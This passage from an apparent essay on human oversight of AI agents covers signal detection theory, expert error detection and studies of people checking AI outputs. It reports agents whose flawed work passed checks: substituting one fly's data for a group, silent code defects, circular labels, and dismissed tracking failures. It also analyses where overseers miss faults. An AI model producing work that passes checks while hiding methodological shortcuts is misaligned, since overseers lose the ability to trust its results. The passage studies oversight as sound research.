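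Collins and Thorne apply this objection to language models. The models learn mainly from text, so they miss the talk in small, closed groups through which physicists learn to ignore a paper like Weber's in 1996. In an earlier study, Collins sent several gravitational-wave physicists a physics professor's radical critique of their detectors. One called it professionally done, but they all chose not to pursue it. Their reasons included never having heard of the author or the journal, the author's thin record, and a style typical of cranky attacks on relativity. However well it talks, a model that has only read about a field would have primary source knowledge, one level below interactional expertise on Collins and Evans's five-level ranking.

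The physicists' method is not much use to an overseer either. They could reject the paper without working through it because crank papers tend to come from unfamiliar people and places, but an agent's sound and unsound plans come from the same model in the same style.

Other philosophers use "tacit knowledge" in a different sense. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports Budding's argument that language models can have tacit knowledge if their internal structure meets conditions that the philosopher Martin Davies set out. Budding and Collins could both be right, since Budding is asking how the model is organised inside and Collins is asking which communities it has learned from.

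Collins and Thorne's main experiment uses the Monty Hall problem. A contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and two hold goats. The host opens another box, reveals a goat and offers a swap. Accepting doubles the contestant's chance of winning the car. In April 2025 Collins and Thorne asked 20 language models what the contestant should do if the game took place after the apocalypse. All 20 models recommended swapping. Collins and Thorne also asked 14 people and discarded four unsuitable replies. The remaining ten people all considered that a survivor might rather have the goat.

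Collins and Thorne argue that models only seem to get cleverer, because people keep writing down solutions for them to absorb. They therefore expect models to pass this test within a year or two, once people have discussed it. This makes their explanation hard to refute, because a later success would fit it as well as the failure did. They also mention a variant in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, which ChatGPT handled perfectly. Probably no one had written about that version beforehand, and they admit they don't know how ChatGPT did it.

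They nonetheless conclude that language models will not exceed human understanding, though they expect the models to surpass people at librarianship. They make an exception for what they call hypernormal sciences, where researchers agree so completely on methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. The essay *faking versus making* similarly distinguishes mathematics, where new results follow from old ones, from fields where later work can overturn what everyone believed.

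### An agent that is better than its overseer

Experiments from 2026 suggest that agents can surpass specialists in more than librarianship. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one part of research judgement, the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from the results. They created eight open-ended problems in AI research and recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem. The experts and the AI models described each experiment to a separate coding agent, which ran it and reported back, so they wrote no code themselves. They could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip.

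The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the best human attempts. On average it reached the same score in less than half the computing time, a ratio of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' computing-time ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The problems had a quick and reliable score, which overseers often lack. Jaffe and Sherburn removed the score from four problems and retested two older models. The models' ratios fell by half or slightly more, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The human experts had worked with the score, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Without a score, both models nearly always built their own tests, and the weaker model's tests often predicted its real results poorly. Devising a good check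 can be a substantial part of the work.

Agents do not surpass people equally at everything. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist, and found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77 per cent of the time. However, this test cannot show that a model has better judgement than the researchers, because such a model would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

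Where the agent is better than the overseer, downward discrimination no longer helps, because the overseer knows less. An unfamiliar step might be a mistake or a good idea that the overseer has not understood. A model directing its own research can also make up for poor foresight by running the experiment, while an overseer who has to decide whether a plan is safe before it runs has to rely on prediction. In another part of *TasteVal*, models had to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. Even the best model closed only about half the gap between the error from guessing that each score would equal the last and the lowest error that random variation allows.

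Even so, an overseer can catch some faults in the work of a better researcher. Breaches of explicit rules are the easiest to catch. Every *TasteVal* problem forbade training on the data reserved for checking progress, and doing so was the most common violation among the submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn threw out. An overseer can recognize this violation without being able to design a better experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI auditor to search the records and confirmed its findings by hand. The auditor found no violations in the final submissions of the strongest models.

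Other faults take more knowledge to notice. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much their scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, whose estimated ratio was also above the experts', rarely repeated an experiment to check a result. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed this in the transcripts they reviewed, and it may not be true of later models. But a researcher who would have scored lower than Fable 5.1 could still have told it that one of its improvements might be due to chance.

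## How experts detect errors, and why they miss them

An overseer who stops many unsafe plans may be good at recognising them, or may just stop a lot of plans, safe or not. Psychologists use signal detection theory to study tasks such as spotting an aircraft on a radar screen. It provides separate measures of how well a person tells faulty cases from sound ones and how readily that person raises the alarm.

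### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose an overseer reads plans and flags those that look unsafe. Flagging an unsafe plan is a hit, letting one through is a miss, and flagging a safe plan is a false alarm. The hit rate, H, is the share of unsafe plans the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of safe plans they flag.

The theory assumes that every plan arouses some degree of suspicion in the overseer. Unsafe plans arouse more on average, but some of them look ordinary, and some safe plans look odd. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes the basic version, in which suspicion follows one bell curve for safe plans and another, equally wide, for unsafe plans. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, the usual unit for the width of a bell curve. When d′ is 0, the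 curves coincide and the overseer can only guess.

The overseer flags every plan that arouses suspicion above some threshold. The criterion, c, is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. When c is 0, the overseer misses unsafe plans at the same rate as they flag safe ones. They need more evidence to flag a plan when c is positive, and less when it is negative.

Nobody can observe suspicion directly, but H and F are enough to calculate both quantities. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use these formulas:

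d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Someone who flags 84 per cent of unsafe plans and 16 per cent of safe ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. Someone who flags 50 per cent of unsafe plans and 2.3 per cent of safe ones also has a d′ of 2, but a c of 1. Both are equally good at telling unsafe plans from safe ones, but the first catches far more of the unsafe plans.

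### Experts checking an AI's ratings

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested whether experts could spot errors in an AI system's judgements. The system watches teaching videos and scores them from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience first scored 12 videos by themselves. They then saw the system's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. Dong and colleagues had altered 34 of the system's 120 scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the system could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

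Dong and colleagues later discarded eight of the altered scores as unfair tests. The experts caught 44 per cent of the other 26, where catching a score meant rating their agreement with it at 1 or 2 out of 5. They also rejected 10 per cent of the correct scores. Since z(0.44) is −0.15 and z(0.10) is −1.28, d′ is about 1.13 and c is about 0.72. The experts could therefore tell correct scores from altered ones moderately well, and they leaned towards accepting what they saw. Larger errors were easier to catch. The experts noticed 29 per cent of two-point errors and 55 per cent of four-point errors.

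The task was easier than overseeing an agent in two respects. More than a quarter of the scores were wrong, so the experts encountered errors often. Anyone could also verify the errors from the video alone, because Dong and colleagues had excluded errors that required outside knowledge.

One of the videos happened to contain an error that viewers could not catch, however carefully they watched, unless they knew when cells copy their DNA. The narrator said that a cell does this in prophase I, the first stage of the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but it does so earlier, before the division begins. The AI system flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored the video by themselves, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

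### A thousand plans

The table shows the average result if an overseer with the same sensitivity and criterion as these experts reviews 1,000 plans, of which 10 are unsafe. It also shows how the result changes if the overseer raises the alarm more readily or gets better at telling unsafe plans from safe ones.

| Overseer | d′ | c | Unsafe plans caught, of 10 | Safe plans flagged, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
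| Like the experts in the video study | 1.13 | 0.72 | 4.4 | 99 |
| Readier to raise the alarm | 1.13 | 0 | 7.1 | 283 |
| Better at telling plans apart | 2.5 | 0.72 | 7.0 | 24 |

Lowering the criterion, so that the overseer raises the alarm more readily, catches 2.7 more unsafe plans but flags 184 more safe ones, or about 67 for each extra unsafe plan caught. Raising the sensitivity catches almost as many unsafe plans and cuts the false alarms by three-quarters. Unsafe plans make up 22 per cent of those the more sensitive overseer flags, compared with 4 per cent for the original overseer and 2 per cent for the one with the lower criterion. People who find that nearly all their alarms are false may stop taking them seriously.

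Telling overseers to be more suspicious, without telling them what to look for, lowers their criterion, while teaching them what an unsafe plan looks like raises their sensitivity. Sensitivity also depends on alertness. A tired overseer who skims a plan loses sensitivity, and rest would restore it, but only to the level that the overseer's knowledge allows.

How low the criterion should be depends on what the mistakes cost. In the basic model, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

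c = ln(β) / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm and β is the number of safe plans per unsafe plan, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm and divided by the cost of a miss. With 99 safe plans for each unsafe one, a c of 0 is right if a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. The experts' criterion of 0.72 would be right if a miss cost about 44 times as much. When an unsafe plan could ruin a firm or injure someone, a ratio far above 99 is easy to justify, and the overseer should flag plans on fairly slight suspicion. The overseer would then flag hundreds of safe plans, and only greater sensitivity could reduce that number without letting more unsafe plans through.

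*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies similar reasoning to people who receive advice from an AI. It finds that leaning towards accepting the advice improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person. But accuracy weights all mistakes equally, so an overseer who follows this rule could be right more often and still let through the few plans that do serious harm.

There is some direct evidence that knowledge and criterion are separate. Benk and Miller asked 290 people in Britain to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some received recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. The recommendations made people accept a theme on less evidence, although they were about as accurate overall as people without help. Participants who knew more about such puzzles had higher sensitivity but the same criterion as everyone else. Benk and Miller conclude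 that experts are as open to this influence as novices. A study of laypeople solving word puzzles is limited support for such a broad claim, but it is a reason not to assume that a knowledgeable overseer will also set a sensible criterion.

Another group received tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Their criterion did not differ significantly from that of people who worked without AI. They averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who received only a recommendation.

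Knowledge can protect doctors from another source of error, the tendency to diagnose whatever disease they have recently had in mind. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* describes an experiment in which 62 physicians encountered certain diseases and later diagnosed similar-looking cases of other diseases. Those who knew the features that distinguish the diseases were less likely to mistake the later cases for the earlier diseases. They and the other physicians had almost the same number of years in practice and had seen about as many cases of the diseases, so general experience is unlikely to explain the difference.

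### When experience produces skill

Some experts recognise trouble before they can explain it. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first say how they knew, but researchers questioned them about particular incidents and identified a range of signs, some not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who knew only adult patients could have drawn the wrong conclusion. The researchers later turned the signs into a course for new nurses.

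Other experts feel just as sure but are wrong. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt strongly that he understood each one, but results from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing. He called this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity.

Kahneman had spent his career studying such failures, while Klein had studied successes such as those of fire commanders. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions: the environment must be regular enough for some signs to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those signs. The expert's feeling of confidence is not a reliable guide.

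Overseeing agents meets the second condition poorly because feedback is often slow or absent. The nurses soon learned from the laboratory whether a baby was infected, but an overseer who refuses a plan never sees what it would have done, and one who approves an unsafe plan may not hear about the damage for months, if at all. If 1 per cent of plans are unsafe and an overseer reads 20 a day, they meet about one unsafe plan every five working days and may not recognise it. Overseers could get more feedback by reviewing test plans with known faults and being told the answers immediately. In Benk and Miller's experiment, the sensitivity of every group rose after ten practice puzzles with feedback.

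Even experienced judges are inconsistent. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein recount, 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores, and nearly every model was more accurate than the clinician it was based on. The models used the same information as the clinicians but weighted it consistently. In signal detection terms, inconsistency widens the bell curves and so lowers d′. An overseer could gain some sensitivity by writing down what they look for and checking every plan for it.

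Such a list works only for problems that somebody has already identified. In many experiments the researcher gives people the problem, but at work someone first has to notice it. Klein, Pliske and colleagues (1999) call this problem detection and define it as the process by which people first become concerned that events may be going wrong in a way that requires action. They analysed 52 incidents and interviewed surgeons and wildland firefighters, and their account gives expertise a central role.

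Klein, Crandall and colleagues (2005) later observed that a problem can begin when a threat appears unexpectedly or a safeguard is missing. Missing safeguards are especially hard to see in a written plan. In the invoice example, every step of the agent's plan might look reasonable by itself, even though no step tells anyone to phone the supplier about the new bank account. The overseer must already expect such a step to notice that it is missing.

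Senior and junior doctors tend to notice different errors. In *Recovery at the edge of error*, Patel, Cohen and colleagues (2011) studied error detection in intensive care, both in the laboratory and at work. Experienced doctors were better at finding errors that were visible only by combining several facts about a patient, and they corrected errors as soon as they noticed them. Doctors still in training found more errors of procedure, were more cautious and took longer to correct errors.

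Both groups made errors as well as detected them. When the researchers planted errors in two written intensive-care cases, none of the experienced doctors found more than half of them. The errors that take experience to detect are probably the more important ones for an overseer of agents. A trainee bookkeeper could notice that an invoice lacks an order number, but would need more experience to connect a new bank account, a payment in three equal parts and a limit of €10,000.

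### Rare and unexpected faults

People can look straight at something obvious and fail to notice it if they are concentrating on something else. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. The radiology review *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which Drew and colleagues asked 24 experienced radiologists to search five chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. Each scan had 100 to 500 images and about ten nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan.

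In one study, 20 of 24 radiologists did not report a gorilla that appeared in the images they were searching. Those 20 spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye-tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it. The radiologists may have ignored it because they were searching for bright spots and it was dark.

The gorilla test is slightly unfair because a gorilla in a lung has no medical meaning. However, *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of such research, also covers experiments in which the unexpected object mattered to the patient, such as a large breast mass. The review adds that radiologists who find one abnormality can become less likely to find others in the same image. An overseer who corrects a wrong date in a plan might similarly feel that the checking is done and miss a more dangerous step later in the plan.

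Expertise has an inconsistent effect on this kind of blindness. Drew and colleagues found that four radiologists saw the gorilla and no novices did, which is a slight advantage for expertise. When counting passes in a basketball game, skilled players are also more likely than beginners to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through it. But *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, which reviews these results, reports that expertise can also make the blindness worse. This may be because experts have learned to ignore what is usually safe to ignore, which helps them except when the danger is there.

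*Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that radiologists are supposed to report abnormalities outside the main purpose of a scan, such as a lung nodule when they are looking for pneumonia, and that they train for this and may use separate search strategies for it. An overseer could likewise read a plan once to see whether it will work and again to see what it might damage. Security reviewers and programmers who check agents' code also have to find faults without being told in advance which ones to expect.

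Faults are also harder to catch when they are rare. In laboratory searches, people miss a larger share of targets when few of the images contain one, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Much of it seems to occur because, after a long run of images without targets, people demand stronger evidence before they report one and stop searching sooner.

This is not simply laziness, because the formula for the best criterion gives a higher value when unsafe plans are rare. If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, and only one plan in 100 is unsafe, an overseer with a d′ of 1.13 should set c at about 4 and approve practically everything. This policy would be right 99 per cent of the time but would stop almost no unsafe plans. People probably do not go that far, but a smaller shift also does damage. If rarity raised the overseer's criterion from 0.72 to 1.22, they would catch 2.6 of the 10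 unsafe plans, down from 4.4, and flag 37 safe ones. An organisation encourages this shift if it judges overseers by how often they are right or how few plans they hold up.

A run of good advice may not make experts careless. *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* did not find that physicians were more likely to accept an incorrect suggestion after receiving many correct ones. This is reassuring, but it may not apply to an overseer who sees hundreds of sound plans in a row from an agent.

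### Checking an answer one already believes

An overseer usually sees the agent's plan before forming a view of their own, which invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports what one already believes. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments in which non-specialists checked a language model's answers to hard questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The model was right three times out of four, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

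In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, asked a model about them, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent but stayed below the 75 per cent that the model achieved alone. Participants who also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation did no better overall, but they were right more often on the questions that the model had got wrong. When people reached the right answer despite the model's initial error, they had usually caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together by asking in several ways. Recchia and colleagues point out that these methods would not work on a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

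The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. They read the model's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by the same model. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73 per cent with it and 74 per cent without. Specialists thought only about 40 per cent of the points were likely to lead a layperson in a useful direction.

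Participants were more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong, so the research helped somewhat. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in a wrong conclusion whenever they confirmed one of the true statements in the answer, of which there can be many. A bonus of $15 for each correct answer did not prevent this for some participants.

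Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation. Trusting a source that is right three times out of four is sensible for someone who knows little about the subject, and hard questions can mislead an unbiased researcher too. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers and also averaged 73 per cent, but their scores varied much more. Two scored about 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two scored only 50 and 58 per cent. With ten people this could be chance, but it suggests that seeing the model's answer first may hold back the best checkers while it helps the weakest. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and laypeople would probably find a newer model's mistakes harder to spot.

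Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants did worse when they had longer conversations with the model. They may have succeeded largely by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. If so, they contributed knowledge that the model lacked, and their advantage would shrink as models learned more.

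Specialists resist wrong advice better than other doctors do, but not reliably. *Do as AI say* reports an experiment in which 28 per cent of radiologists rejected every piece of incorrect advice, compared with 17 per cent of physicians in internal and emergency medicine. Another 28 per cent of the radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, as did 42 per cent of the other physicians. Some of these doctors had fairly high overall accuracy, so an organisation can't use accuracy alone to identify those who follow bad advice.

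### From noticing to acting

An overseer who notices a fault still has to act on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring and intervention as separate processes. Even with the authority to step in, an overseer may hesitate because stopping the system is costly, the fault might be harmless, or someone else seems responsible. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the matter to the other.

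The teaching-video study is weak evidence of such a gap between recognising an error and acting on it. The experts scored the videos themselves before seeing the AI's scores. They revised 21 per cent of their own scores after seeing an altered AI score and 17 per cent after seeing a correct one, and Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings. But an expert who realised that the AI's score was wrong had good reason to keep their own.

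A medication error in an emergency department is a clearer example. A psychiatrist wrote an order for 200 mg of Lamictal, an anticonvulsant, on a whiteboard, and staff misread the final "l" in the name as a 1 and the dose as 1,200 mg. The nurse and the pharmacist both knew enough to notice that the dose was very large and required many pills, but neither questioned it, apparently because they assumed that whoever ordered it had a reason. The patient took the overdose and developed a tremor.

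An overseer can easily make the same assumption about an agent that is usually right. In the example of 1,000 plans, the more sensitive overseer recognises 7.0 of the 10 unsafe ones. If they object to only six in ten of those, they stop 4.2, slightly fewer than the less sensitive overseer who acts on every suspicion.

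## Domain knowledge and the faults it reveals

An overseer with domain knowledge, meaning knowledge of the field the agent works in, knows what sound work looks like, so some faults stand out at once. They also know which checks would expose less obvious faults. A bookkeeper reading the invoice agent's report would be surprised by an electricity bill ten times the usual size. They would also know that a bill paid twice is easy to miss in a long list of payments, but that comparing the firm's records with the supplier's statement will reveal it.

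Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how experts, notably chess masters, recognise patterns at a glance. According to *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026), experts organise their knowledge in structures that link surface features to underlying causes. This lets them recognise meaningful patterns without reasoning through each case, but only within their own specialty.

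Two cases from the computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork show that choosing the right check matters just as much. Biologists and computer scientists there test whether agents complete ordinary laboratory tasks in ways that scientists would accept.

### One fly for the whole group

In one task, the agent had to compare the forward speed of fruit flies with a small LED on and off. Software had estimated each fly's speed in every frame of a video. By the laboratory's norm, the agent should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group. Instead, it picked a single fly with plenty of labelled data and in effect copied that fly's figures to stand in for all the others.

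The result fell within the tolerance the team had set because the chosen fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed. The team at first believed the agent had succeeded, and discovered the substitution only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its numbers.

A made-up example shows how much luck this took. Suppose five flies speed up by 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 millimetres per second when the light comes on, an average of 5. An agent that copied the third fly's value would report the correct average, while one that copied the first fly's value would report 1.

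To see the fault, a person had to know that flies differ from one another and that the experiment was about the group, so one fly could not represent the rest. The output file did not reveal this. A programmer without that knowledge might have seen in the code that it used only one fly and taken this for an efficient shortcut, especially because the answer was right. A biologist would also have known to ask for the figures for each fly, because real flies would not all have the same speed, as copies of one fly would.

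Other researchers have encountered this kind of fault often enough to name it. *BixBench3* (2026), a set of computational biology tasks for testing agents, includes an automated judge of how the agent worked. It has one label, "wrong method substitution", for using a materially different method from the required one, and another for using the right method with the wrong settings. The judge compares the agent's work with written guidance on method, so somebody with domain knowledge has to write that guidance first.

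### A shift of one frame

In another of the laboratory's tasks, the agent had to decide for each video frame whether a fly's leg was planted on the ground or swinging through the air. Software tracks the positions of the leg tips, and the agent turns them into speeds, smooths out the noise and applies a cutoff. For example, a leg might count as planted below 20 millimetres per second and swinging above it.

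The project's lead researcher began checking such an analysis by plotting a left and a right leg together. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, an earlier step in the analysis has gone wrong. He also knew that the labels make sense only while the fly is walking, because a grooming fly also moves its legs. The agent therefore has to line up the leg speeds with a second file that records, frame by frame, whether the fly is walking.

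When an agent moves data between programming languages, it can introduce an error that passes both checks. Python numbers the items in a list from 0 and MATLAB numbers them from 1, so frame 100 in MATLAB is frame 99 in Python. If the agent doesn't convert the numbering, every label shifts by one frame, but the code still runs and the plot still looks plausible. Passi and Singh present this as a known hazard and don't describe a particular run in which it happened.

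The plot of the two legs cannot reveal the shift, because the lines still alternate. Labels in the middle of a long step stay correct, since neighbouring frames have the same label. The wrong labels all fall where a foot lifts or lands, and researchers studying walking need to time those moments correctly.

To catch this fault, an overseer who knows about flies also has to know that counting works differently in the two languages and that the agent's data passed between them. A good check would be to find a video frame where a foot visibly leaves the ground and see whether the label changes at the same frame. A biologist who had always left the programming to colleagues might never think of this check. The domain knowledge needed to oversee an agent can therefore include its tools and file formats as well as the subject of the work.

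### Knowing what to look at and how much error matters

In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) divided a similar analysis of fly behaviour into seven stages and tested agents on it. The agents did well where they had labelled examples and a score to improve. Several of their solutions for locating points on a fly's body, or for recognising when a fly was walking, were at least as good as the scientists' own. But when they had to track whole flies through a video and had no score to improve, all 12 attempts failed.

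Scientists check this kind of tracking by drawing the tracked positions over the video and by devising measures for different types of mistake. Some of the agents also looked at images of their results, but often misread the images, or noticed a problem and dismissed it as harmless. One agent submitted tracks that were beside the flies instead of on them, along with many false detections.

Anyone who looked at the tracks drawn over the video could have seen that the tracks missed the flies. The scientists' advantage was knowing to draw the tracks over the video. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and newer models may interpret images better.

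An overseer also needs domain knowledge to decide how large an error can be before it matters. Horstmann and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark that accepted cell-counting programs with an average error of up to 30 cells, although some images contained as few as nine. On such an image, a program that found no cells would have an error of only nine. Someone who knew the images would have seen that this threshold was useless, but others might have thought it strict.

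The scientists' own work also contained errors. When agents kept failing on the same experiments, the team looked more closely and found that the reference solution had some coordinates the wrong way round. Other mistakes, in the definitions of the scientists' measurements, had survived several rounds of peer review. An overseer who assumed the agent was wrong whenever it disagreed with accepted work would have missed these errors.

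### Silent defects in code

These laboratory cases show what a knowledgeable person can see, but not how much more often such a person catches faults than someone who knows less. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from programming. The researchers asked 36 people with at least basic Python to write six short functions each with the help of a coding agent. The agent's first version was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment explained why. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the check but broke a requirement in the brief. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

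Each silent defect had a simple test that would expose it. The table shows how many people fixed each one.

| Function | Silent defect | What would reveal it | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member billing | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund, which should leave zero | 9 of 12 |
| Class tags | Ends up treating "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | The same tag in capitals and small letters | 6 of 12 |
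| Waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | An earlier request lower down the list | 5 of 11 |
| Equipment status | Keeps a machine's first listed reading, not the latest | Readings out of order | 4 of 12 |
| Attendance | Drops members from their second class | One member in two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Room schedule | Merges back-to-back classes | One class starting as another ends | 1 of 12 |

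People who rated themselves better at Python fixed more of the defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The comparison between skill levels rests on only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The beginners fixed about 2 of 12 defects and the advanced programmers about 8 of 14, so a few different results would have changed the comparison considerably. The overall link between skill and success was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041). Self-ratings are also a rough measure of skill, since a modest expert and an overconfident intermediate programmer may choose the same label.

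The particular defect mattered at least as much as the person's skill. Billing may have been the easiest because everybody knows what a refund should do to a bill. The room schedule code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", and exposing that fault required somebody to think of one class starting exactly when another ends. The researchers had not noticed such large differences in difficulty when they piloted the tasks.

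Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far people got in each of the 71 silent-defect cases with a usable result. In 65, the person did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic check. In 40, they examined a risk specific to the task. In 35 of those, the check produced evidence of the defect, and in 30 the person recognised what the evidence meant. They then fixed the defect in 26 cases. People fixed two more defects by another route, for a total of 28.

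Most failures happened early. In 29 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, the person ran no extra check or only a generic one, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five more, the person tested for a plausible problem that was not there. They might, for instance, test the billing function with a cancelled charge, which it handled correctly, and never try a refund.

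Once people saw evidence of the defect, they recognised it six times out of seven. In these tasks, then, the scarcer ability was knowing what to test, which would raise an overseer's sensitivity in the signal detection sense. One participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether capital letters mattered, so they tested this and the code failed. But the figures for the stages combine all skill levels, so they don't show whether the advanced programmers were better at choosing tests or at interpreting the results.

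People had little idea when they had missed a defect. In 79 per cent of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was 4.08 even for the room schedule, where 11 of 12 people left the defect in place. Less experienced programmers succeeded less often but were no less confident. An organisation therefore can't rely on overseers to say when a task is beyond them.

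The time people spent on a task was a better guide to whether they had caught the defect than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the defect, so the difference does not prove that slower checking works better.

The participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and their success with silent defects then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks led them to recognise the defect. They can't have learned much Python in between, so some of them probably had the necessary knowledge from the start but didn't use it until they knew that passing code could be wrong. Practice with the tasks may also have helped.

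The effect of a warning may not last. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence.

The tasks were much simpler than most work that people give to agents. Each involved one function, and several participants' remarks suggest that they did not try as hard as they would have at work. One said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked a serious one more. The defects were also functional, producing a wrong total or an incomplete list. The results suggest that better programmers more often notice when code produces the wrong result, but they do not establish that the same people would notice when a plan reaches the right result in a dangerous way, for example by deleting the only copy of the billing records to make room for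 a corrected version.

### Experts who miss faults in their own field

Domain knowledge helps only if the overseer uses it, and experts often don't. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company half an hour to work with an AI agent to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company. The data did not record who had left, as the brief stated, so the participants needed a sensible substitute for that information.

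Without human guidance, the agent made up substitute labels from the same information it then used to make the prediction. It was as if it had labelled everyone who worked more than 50 hours a week as a leaver, and then used working hours to predict who would leave. A model like this can score above 90 per cent without having learned anything about why people leave.

Fifteen participants produced a model, and 11 of the models had this flaw, which none of their builders noticed. Only two participants, both experienced data scientists, spotted the circularity or deliberately avoided it. Still, four of the six experts who built a model submitted a flawed one, compared with seven of the nine novices. Ma and colleagues classified participants as experts or novices by how the participants rated themselves, and the groups are too small for the difference to be reliable.

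The experts who understood their results best explored the data themselves, divided the problem into steps and questioned the agent's choices, whereas novices more often pasted in the brief and accepted what came back. But three of the eight experts couldn't answer any of the questions about their own model afterwards. One of them had handed the work to three subagents and run out of time before reviewing the result.

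The people who took this care understood their models better but finished less of the task. Participants had only half an hour for an assignment that the company had originally given job applicants several days to complete. With more time, more of the experts might have found the flaw. But an employer who judged the work by how finished it looked would have preferred many of the notebooks whose writers understood them least.

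Participants also reviewed a flawed analysis without AI help. In one of its planted errors, the analysis reported a correlation of −0.005, which means practically no relationship, and then explained what a negative relationship would mean. Nobody caught this, although the group included five data scientists. Most of them did catch errors stated openly in the text, such as a decision to exclude everyone who did not use a certain tool. Attentive reading was enough to find those, but catching the correlation error required comparing the explanation with the number.

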